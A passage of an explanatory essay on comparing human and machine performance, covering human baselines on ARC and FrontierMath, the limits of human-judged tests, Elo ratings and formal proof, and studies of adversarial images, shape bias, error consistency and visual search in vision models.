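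The human score also depends on how many attempts people get. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on the first version of the test, found that the average person solved 47.8% of the evaluation puzzles at the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. Of these puzzles, 98.8% were solved by at least one person. Some participants dropped out before finishing, so the three-attempt figure could be between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how well they would have done.

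GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is higher than every figure in the table except the 100%. The model is clearly superhuman on these puzzles compared with the average participant. Nobody has published a strong solver's score on all 120 ranking puzzles, so we don't know how the model compares with the best person.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition used to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty specialists and exceptional undergraduates formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model at the time, solved 22%, which is above the average team's score but below the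 combined score.

Epoch AI considered the human score of 19% too low, because no team had a specialist in all four of the advanced fields, and 35% too high, because it gave people eight tries at each problem and the model one. The competition also had a larger share of the hardest problems than the full benchmark does. Adjusting for that raised the two human scores to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly double its measured score of 19% on the full benchmark, so it may have inflated the human scores too.

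The choice between these figures no longer matters, because models have passed them all. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. That is far above even the 52%, though people with weeks instead of an afternoon would surely have solved more.

### When the answer key stops at the human level

Another difficulty appears at scores like these, and better recruitment can't fix it. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that tests that rely on human judgement stop working just as systems become better than the judges. He worries that nobody may notice when a system far better than the top humans arrives.

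His main example is chess. In 1970, researchers could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves, and the grades would have tracked playing strength for decades. The method would have started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and a decade later the grades would have been useless as a measure of playing strength.

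When the expert labels used for scoring contain errors, a more accurate program can score lower. If experts label a set of medical scans and are right 90% of the time, a program that copies them, mistakes included, scores 100%, while one that is always right scores 90%. Improving from expert level to perfect accuracy would therefore lower the score by ten points, and the developers might well discard the better program. The CheXNet study, which scored readers by their agreement with one another, had a small version of this flaw.

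Showing people the system's answer before they finalise the answer key can correct the key when they recognise a right answer they had missed. The yellow taxi got its label this way. Volkov and colleagues took difficult photographs on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with their trained annotators, and showed the annotators its answers. The annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. The method doesn't help with a tumour that no doctor can see on the scan even after a program has marked the spot.

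**Head-to-head play** does without human judges altogether. Chess organisations rate players with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. After a game in which A actually scores $S_A$, the new rating is $R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$, and the constant $K$ sets how fast ratings move.

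Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5, scoring 58% of the points. A player who kept that up over many games would be about 58 rating points stronger, a modest lead. But six games are too few to establish such a lead. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, the same calculation would have put him 58 rating points ahead.

With a program rated 3,500 and a grandmaster rated 2,800, the Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected 1.75 points from 100 games. One extra draw would cut the estimated gap from 700 points to about 655, so games against people give an imprecise rating for such a program. Programs therefore play one another, and a chain of close contests connects the strongest programs to weaker ones that people can still test by playing them. Manheim notes that this is how we know chess programs took around a decade after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the best grandmasters.

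Elo ratings need a contest with a winner, so they don't apply to tasks like labelling a photograph. Like win rates, they can also hide a weakness that an opponent could exploit.

**Machine-checked proof** works for mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No human grader had to be as good as the prover, because people only had to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

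Such a check shows that a result is right, and the long history of failed attempts shows that people hadn't managed it before. The check doesn't show how much of the work the machine did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude pulled far ahead near the end, after Alpöge had guided the approach. The method also doesn't work for perception, because no set of axioms determines what is in a photograph.

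**Real outcomes** are the most promising way to check perception, because they can prove both people and machines wrong. If doctors see nothing on a patient's scan, follow-up can show whether a visible cancer develops within a year. Manheim doubts that anyone will bother to look. Treatment is even harder to check, because if doctors reject a program's unusual prescription, nobody finds out what it would have done. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to the program's choice or the doctor's, but only if the doctors were willing to follow advice they thought was bad.

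Driving has large-scale outcome data. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Because the analysis counts crashes, nobody had to judge whether the car saw the road correctly. The gap is also large enough that the cars would still have fewer crashes even if the human estimate were quite inaccurate.

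The result holds for the roads and conditions in which the cars drove. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. An average over 270 million miles can easily hide a weakness in a situation that uncommon. The cars also keep to the speed limit, as Manheim points out, so the data can't show whether they would still be safer at higher speeds. The crash rate also measures the whole system, so cautious driving could produce much of the low rate even if the car perceived the road no better than an attentive person does.

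## Whether people and machines are tested under equal conditions

A human baseline can mislead even when it comes from well-chosen, well-paid people, because they and the system may have been tested under different conditions. One side may have had practice, a sharper picture or a shorter list of possible answers. The gap between their scores may then result from those differences and be a poor measure of what either side can perceive.

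### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists approach this problem using a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Performance is what a system does on a test, while competence is what it can do when nothing incidental holds it back. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip. Someone who speaks only English and can't understand a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence.

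Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should test machines the way psychologists already test infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall.

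Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

In a species-fair comparison, people and machines face equivalent limits on input, time and ways of answering. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or choosing a different version of the task for each.

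Much of Firestone's evidence comes from adversarial images, which are altered or built to make a model misclassify them. A small patch of noise in one corner can change a network's answer from "daisy" to "jaguar", while a person still sees a daisy. Many researchers took such errors as proof that networks and people process pictures very differently.

### Giving the machine a human eye

Some adversarial alterations are too faint for the eye to detect, and a few are too small to change a single pixel on an ordinary screen. People may be unaffected by them because the signal never reaches the brain. To test this, researchers need to make alterations that the eye does transmit to the brain.

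In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave image-recognition networks an artificial retina, a layer that blurred each picture towards its edges, much as human vision does. They then altered photographs until an ensemble of ten networks mistook cats for dogs, spiders for snakes or broccoli for cabbage, or vice versa. The alterations were visible, changing pixels by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels.

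Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, less time than the eyes usually rest on one point. Flickering patterns then appeared to cut short further processing, and the person chose between two labels. For comparison, the researchers also added each alteration to the photograph upside down. This kept the alteration's strength but removed almost all its effect on networks, which changed their answer on fewer than 1.5% of these pictures.

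People made more mistakes with the working alterations than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. They appear to have analysed the same data rather than replicated the experiment, since the number of participants matches in every picture group. On other trials both labels were wrong, so a person might see an aeroplane and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than they would have by chance, which blurring alone would not have caused.

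Firestone counts this as a success for giving machines human limits, but the design doesn't isolate the artificial retina, because the researchers also used ten networks at once, strong alterations and a very short exposure. They never tested people on pictures made without the retina layer, and they illustrated its effect with only one example, a cat. With unlimited time, people generally named the original animal or vegetable. Even then, Veerabadran and colleagues found that 50 people made more errors on the cats and dogs with the working alterations (13.5%) than with the controls (8.9%). The alterations may simply have hidden some useful details.

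### Giving people the machine's list of answers

A network trained on ImageNet has to pick one of 1,000 labels. It can't answer "some grey bars on a swirling background", as a person would, so it may answer "crossword puzzle" because no other label fits better. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) put people in the same position. In eight online experiments, most with about 200 participants, they showed people images that had fooled networks. In seven of the experiments, people had to guess the machine's answer.

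In the simplest experiment, people saw 48 abstract patterns, each with the network's label and a random wrong one. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. When the researchers asked only "What is this?", 90% did.

The 88% and 90% are shares of participants, not of answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average person in these two experiments matched the network on about 10% of the patterns, or five out of 48. Guessing would produce one match. None of the 335 participants matched the network on half or more of the patterns.

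Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded people would do under this rule. The probability of $k$ matches by pure guessing is

$$P(k)=\binom{48}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k},$$

so about 37% of blindfolded people would get exactly one match and 26% would get two or more. The rule would count 26% plus half of 37%, or about 45% of them, as agreeing with the machine.

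The result also depends on which wrong labels people are offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten such patterns, each of which a network had labelled with more than 99% confidence when all 1,000 of its labels were available. People chose from four labels for each pattern. When the alternatives were random, they chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a pattern with a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With images like television static, which the researchers made to fool two well-known networks, people agreed with the networks no more often than expected by chance.

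People can evidently use colour and rough shape to rule out bad options. This explains only a small part of the networks' strange behaviour. Cutting the list to two labels limits people, but it also removes 998 ways of disagreeing with the network. The 2019 journal version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* is more cautious than the preprint and concludes that this challenge to human-machine similarity "may not be as simple as it appears".

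### Fainter alterations and better networks

Veerabadran and colleagues later tested much fainter alterations without a time limit. In their most telling experiment, 389 people saw two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, each altered towards a different category. They had to choose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. This comparison can reveal whether the alterations influence people even when everyone recognises the omelette.

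When pictures were changed by at most 2 brightness levels out of 256, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that had played no part in making the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is tiny but reliable. It can't come from people choosing the more distorted picture, because their choice between the same two versions changed with the question. People rarely misnamed such pictures when they saw one at a time.

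Researchers found a much larger effect when they changed the networks. In adversarial training, developers include altered pictures in the training data so that small alterations are less likely to change the network's answer. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) used networks of one design that differed only in how much of this training they had received. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

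Alterations made with the standard network hardly affected people. At the same strength, alterations made with an adversarially trained network led people to name a different animal about 90% of the time. The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Much of the earlier gap between people and networks therefore came from how developers had trained the networks. However, if most people no longer see the original animal, it is debatable whether they are making a mistake or the picture now shows something else.

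People and networks can share a weakness and still sort pictures differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each given different labels by two of four adversarially trained networks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit. Each network predicted an individual's choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy.

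The design partly explains the networks' poor result. The two networks disagree about every picture and there are only two labels, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, and the networks' average agreement with people has to be about 50%. The result does show that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. Another 17 adversarially trained networks, which had no part in making the pictures, provide a better measure. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. People and networks had the same answer options in this 14-point comparison, but the pictures were designed to make networks of this type disagree.

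### Letting each side choose its own pictures

Testing people and machines in the same way can be unfair. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because the same reward would not motivate all three. Firestone recommends adapting tests to people and machines in a similar way when identical materials would favour one side.

In an earlier study, Ullman and colleagues measured a "recognition gap" in people and computer programs. They cropped photographs or lowered their resolution, step by step, until most people could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped suddenly from one step to the next, and the gap is the size of that drop. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for programs on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues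 concluded that human vision relies on features that the programs lacked.

Those crops, however, were the ones at which people had failed. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, instead chose crops based on where a network failed. They cropped each photograph until the network's probability for the right answer fell below one half, then measured the drop in probability at that point. This gap was 0.99 for the network, and the supposed difference between people and machines disappeared. An intervening study had already found the reverse, with people showing a small gap on crops chosen for a machine.

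The search procedure explains part of this. It stops where an observer's score falls below 50%, so the observer used to choose the crops must show some drop there, while the other need not. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.99 is a change in one network's confidence and 0.71 is a change in the share of people who were right. The experiment removes the evidence for a deep difference, but it doesn't show that people and networks stop recognising the object for the same reason. Funke and colleagues add that people and networks still need different details to recognise it.

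### Five checks and two more experiments

Funke and colleagues recommend five checks for anyone who compares human and machine vision:

1. Isolate the mechanism under study from everything else that differs between the two sides.
2. Align the experimental conditions, and state the differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is enough to do the task from one that the task requires.
4. Test whether the finding holds for other tasks and pictures.
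5. Resist human bias in designing the experiment and interpreting the results.

A simple-looking task shows why the checks matter. Each picture contained three to nine connected straight segments that either formed a closed shape or stayed open, plus some shorter distracting lines. People identified the closed shape 88.4% of the time. A standard network, ResNet-50, reached 99.95% after training on such pictures. By the usual rule, it was superhuman at this task.

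The researchers then tested ResNet-50 on 15 variations without further training. It handled curved lines and extra segments, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still reached nearly 90% on the original task, although no patch that small can show whether a large shape is closed. It relied on a side effect of how the researchers drew the pictures, which was that a short segment with a loose end nearly always belonged to an open shape. ResNet-50 seems to have used a different method, because it still did well when the distracting lines also had short segments, while the patch-based network did not.

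The other experiment concerns Firestone's own example of a deep difference between people and machines. Kim and colleagues had trained networks to decide whether two shapes in a picture were the same. People learned one of these puzzles from six examples, but the best network was still near chance after a million. This failure resembled Nim's failure with grammar, and Firestone argued that none of the usual excuses applied, since the shapes were easy to see and people and networks chose between the same two answers.

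Kim and colleagues had used small networks. Funke and colleagues took the larger ResNet-50, which had already learned from ImageNet photographs, and trained it on 28,000 examples of each puzzle. It reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles, including those about sameness. Networks of this type can therefore learn to recognize sameness, but they learn it slowly, and Firestone, who cited an earlier version of the work, called such solutions inefficient. But a person who needs six examples has spent a lifetime looking at things that match or don't, so the number of examples is not a fair measure of learning speed.

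### Human-centred bias and endless excuses

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to AI. Researchers may expect a network to be nearly perfect before they credit it with an ability, while overlooking the mistakes people make on the same task. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly do badly on Brain-Score, a ranking of how brain-like models are, despite having a human brain.

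Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of this bias. "Auxiliary oversight" means treating every failure as a lack of competence when something incidental may have caused it. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a success because the machine used a method that humans don't. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still be good at addition if the method works for new numbers, whereas one that looks up memorised sums is not.

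One example of an incidental cause is unequal preparation in a test of grammar. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no preparation. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

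The opposite danger is that a defender can excuse any failure, and if no failure counts as evidence against competence, calling a system competent explains nothing. It can be hard to decide whether a failure shows a lack of competence, as a dispute over letter puzzles illustrates. Language models did well at completing patterns such as ABC to ABE, but their scores dropped when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

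If a model's failure on puzzles with new alphabets is blamed on trouble with counting, that explanation should be testable. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle actually lower the score and that it be separate from the ability under test. Counting could meet both conditions, and a researcher could check by giving the model a tool that reports only a letter's position. If the model then solves the puzzles, counting was the obstacle. If it has every position right and still fails, counting doesn't explain the failure. People should get the same tool, in case it makes the puzzles easier for them too.

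Help given to a machine during a test must also not teach it the ability being tested. Most networks once labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", because they relied on texture where people rely on shape. After researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture was no guide to the category, the networks answered "cat". Because training changes a network, this result shows only that a network of this type can learn to use shape, not, as Firestone concludes, that the networks could have used shape all along. Lampinen's results with worked examples in the prompt are better evidence of an existing ability because the examples left the models themselves unchanged, although a model can also learn something from such examples.

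Researchers can sometimes examine a network's internal workings to check whether a poor test score hides an ability. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small network that learned a type of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its test score. Such direct evidence is much harder to get from a large model.

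### What to allow the person opposite a 2026 system

Many current systems can crop and enlarge parts of a picture, run code on it and reason at length before answering. A person is then being compared with a model and the software around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of the work. As GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, the harness can change a score a great deal, so anyone making a claim has to specify whether they mean the model or the whole system.

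For a claim about a job, such as reading X-rays in a clinic, people and machines should each have whatever they would normally use at work. A claim about perception requires more closely matched conditions, and whether to allow a tool depends on what it does.

Letting a model crop images mostly makes up for a limit on image input that people don't have. At its "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra receives a shrunken copy of an image that is 2,048 pixels square. Splitting the image into four crops, each 1,024 pixels square, would preserve every pixel and keep each crop within the model's patch limit. People move their eyes to see different parts of an image, so banning cropping would be like making a person stare at one spot. The person should in turn get the original file on a good screen, with a zoom control and time to look around.

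Researchers need to take more care when a system can run code. Suppose a picture shows two lines, one 200 pixels long and the other 203. Few people could tell by eye which is longer, but a system that counts the pixels with code will get it right every time, as will a person with an image editor. If only the system has such a tool, the test compares measurement with eyesight. Neither side should have the tool in a test of judging length, because that is the ability being tested. Both can have a calculator in a test of reading charts, where arithmetic is incidental. If the code calls a separate recognition program, the researchers should also report that program's score on its own.

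Millière and Rathkopf note that a model can fail a problem with a small allowance for reasoning and solve it with a larger one, and people also do worse when they have to hurry. Giving both sides the same number of minutes wouldn't make the test fair, since a model can do far more than a person in a minute on some tasks and needs longer on others. Researchers could instead test each side at several time limits and publish all the scores. If people stop improving with extra time and the model is still ahead, lack of time doesn't explain the gap.

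## Whether equal scores mean similar perception

A person and a model can take the same test under fair conditions, get the same score and still see very differently. Suppose each labels 100 photographs and gets 90 right. The person's ten mistakes may be on blurred photographs, while the model's are on animals seen from behind.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore compared people and networks item by item. They measured error consistency, the extent to which two observers err on the same items beyond what would be expected from their accuracies alone.

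### How error consistency works

Both observers answer the same items, and the researcher marks each answer right or wrong. The observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. The content of a wrong answer doesn't matter, so a person who labels a cat as a dog counts as agreeing with a model that labels the same cat as a truck.

Two accurate observers will agree on most items by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is

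$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. A statistic called Cohen's kappa then compares the observed agreement with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Kappa is 1 if both observers get exactly the same items wrong, 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less than that.

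For two observers who are each 90% accurate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 90% of the items, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. On a test of 100 items, this means they are both wrong on five, where one would be expected by chance. At the same accuracy, kappa would be 1 if they shared all ten mistakes and −0.11 if they shared none.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give an interpretation of kappa for observers of equal accuracy. A kappa of 0.44 would result if one observer copied the other's successes and failures on 44% of the items and responded independently on the rest.

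People don't all make the same mistakes, so a kappa of 1 is too strict a target for a model. Researchers calculate kappa for every pair of people and use the average as a ceiling. A model that reaches it is as consistent with people as they are with one another. This ceiling depends on the test and on who took it. The published error counts give a kappa of about 0.23 for the two ImageNet annotators who labelled the same 204 photographs. It falls to about 0.14 without the two photographs on which both were marked wrong because of a faulty official label.

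Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on accuracy. If a person is 70% accurate and a model is 90% accurate, they can agree on at most 80% of items, which limits kappa to 0.41. A model that makes no mistakes has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes some. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can therefore look less human just because it is better at the task. They recommend items hard enough to keep accuracy at around 75%, and at least 1,000 answers from each observer.

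A high kappa doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Two observers may also fail on the same photographs just because those photographs are too dark.

### Texture and shape, from 2018 to 2026

Much of this research grew out of an experiment on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the cat with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for image recognition.) People and networks chose among 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

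$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the cases where they chose either one, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

The 2020 study of error consistency used the same pictures, along with line drawings and silhouettes, to compare sixteen networks with ten people. On the pictures with conflicting cues, the average kappa was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, had an average kappa of 0.080 with people. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another, even when the networks' designs differed considerably.

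Consistency with people has since risen. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of models on unusual pictures, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the early gap to differences in accuracy. In that study's own comparison, networks were about as consistent with one another (0.23) as two monkeys' brains were (0.22), but less consistent with the brains (0.13).

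Klein and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which had tested 52 models and several people on distorted photographs. They repeatedly drew random samples from the original answers and recalculated the scores each time to see how much they varied. People were still more consistent with one another than with the models. But every model's margin of error overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data aren't enough to tell which of two similarly ranked models is more human-like.

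The claim about texture has held up less well. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the 2018 pictures had texture across the whole background, while the shape filled only part of the frame. People also answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the first point by removing the background texture. This raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs had.

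Burgert and colleagues had twenty people and a range of networks label pictures with one kind of information removed at a time, and measured how much of its original accuracy each observer kept. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall shape, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts.

A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was removed, and 83% when the picture was cut into nine shuffled pieces. With 36 pieces it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. A network that relied mainly on texture should have done better with 36 pieces, because each square still contained its texture. Shuffling adds artificial edges, which may account for some of the loss. A ResNet-50 trained by more recent methods kept 62%, so the training caused much of the weakness.

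In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape-bias formula. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When networks could give the 2018 pictures any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they identified the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. Their "preference" for texture was measured on a test where they mostly recognised neither cue. The older networks depended on small details more than people do, but the evidence doesn't support the simple claim that people see shapes and machines see textures.

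### Gestalt grouping in 45 models

In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists studied how people organise what they see into groups and wholes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested whether 45 models organise images in the same way. Twenty-three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were smaller vision-language models that anyone can download. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers and don't answer in words.

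The models did four tasks, and the researchers compared their answers with data from earlier studies of people:

- **Silhouettes:** name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories.
- **Colours:** pick the odd one out of three coloured marks, in 120 sets.
- **Objects:** pick the odd one out of three photographed objects, in 500 sets.
- **Series:** count the groups of same-coloured points in 40 scatterplots.

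Only the silhouettes allow a full comparison of errors, because each has a correct answer and individual responses from ten people. Those people were 71.9% accurate on average, and their average kappa with one another was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those also reached the human ceiling for kappa. The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of that ceiling.

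| Observer | Accuracy on silhouettes | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten people | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP, an image encoder trained with text | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

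Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its errors were much less like humans'. The difference in accuracy didn't make this inevitable, since two observers who are 81.2% and 71.9% accurate could have a kappa of up to about 0.74. But Athreya and Malladi overstate this when they say that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary, because the limit on kappa tightens as a model approaches a perfect score.

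The ten people also varied widely, with accuracies from 59% to 84% and kappas between pairs of them from 0.15 to 0.81. Only GPT-5.4-Pro scored above the best person, and its 85.1% excludes six silhouettes it gave no usable answer for. For most of the 34 models, the margin of error on accuracy includes the human average. Small differences in kappa mean little with only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 items that Klein and colleagues recommend. The study is good evidence that a model's accuracy doesn't always indicate how human-like its errors are, but weaker evidence about which model is the most human-like.

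Success on one task was also a weak predictor of success on the others. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, matched people's usual choice on 40.4% of the object sets, while a program that always picked the same position would have matched 39%. The best model on the object sets, GPT-5.5, reached 56.2%. People matched the usual choice 86.3% of the time when tested again.

The scatterplots tested whether models share the human limit of telling apart only about 6 to 12 colour groups at once. A model with this limit should start to fail at around that number, but none of the model types showed this pattern.

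### Visual search

Psychologists have long studied attention by asking people to find one object among others. A yellow square among blue squares "pops out", and adding more blue squares hardly slows people down. Finding it among yellow circles and blue squares takes longer as more shapes are added, because no single feature sets it apart.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave this task to 1,250 people and three small Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. Each display contained between 4 and 256 items, and the question was whether one of them was a plain yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a plain yellow cube. Half of the displays contained this target. The 6,300 pictures covered nine kinds of search.

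The same kinds of search were hard for people and models. Across the 18 combinations of search type and flat or three-dimensional display, the rank correlation between human and model error rates was 0.82. The correlation between people's response times and the models' error rates was higher, at 0.91. When the target had a unique colour, the models made errors on fewer than 5% of displays at every display size.

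But those figures average over displays with and without a target, which hides a large difference. When the target was absent, people made fewer mistakes and, except in the easiest searches, took longer to answer. The models often seemed to favor one answer regardless of the display. With 256 items, when the other items were yellow circles and blue squares, they were wrong at most 9% of the time if the target was present and more than 50% of the time if it was absent. In the hardest three-dimensional search, they missed up to 79% of the targets but were almost always right when there was none.

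People and models also reacted differently when the researchers added blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares. The models did worse, but people did better, probably because they could ignore everything blue and check only the yellow items.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models share people's broad pattern of difficulty but arrive at their answers differently. The correlation of 0.82 can only show the broad similarity, because it compares averages for whole conditions, not mistakes on individual pictures. A model that always answers "present" and one that guesses at random would both be wrong on about half the displays, but they would make different mistakes. The three models were also small and answered without extended reasoning or tools for zooming in, so the results can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same biases.

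### Three-dimensional shape

People can usually recognise an unfamiliar object from a new angle, but computer models long failed at this. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report the first model to match people at this for arbitrary objects. Each trial shows two pictures of one object from different angles and one picture of a different object, and the task is to pick out the different object. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to abstract shapes, and more than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

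The model, VGGT, learned from sets of pictures of the same scene taken from different positions. It was trained to predict where the camera had been and how far away each part of the scene was, and it also estimated its confidence in the depth predictions. Bonnen and colleagues gave it the pictures two at a time and counted as its answer the object whose pairings produced the lowest confidence. They did not train it further for the test.

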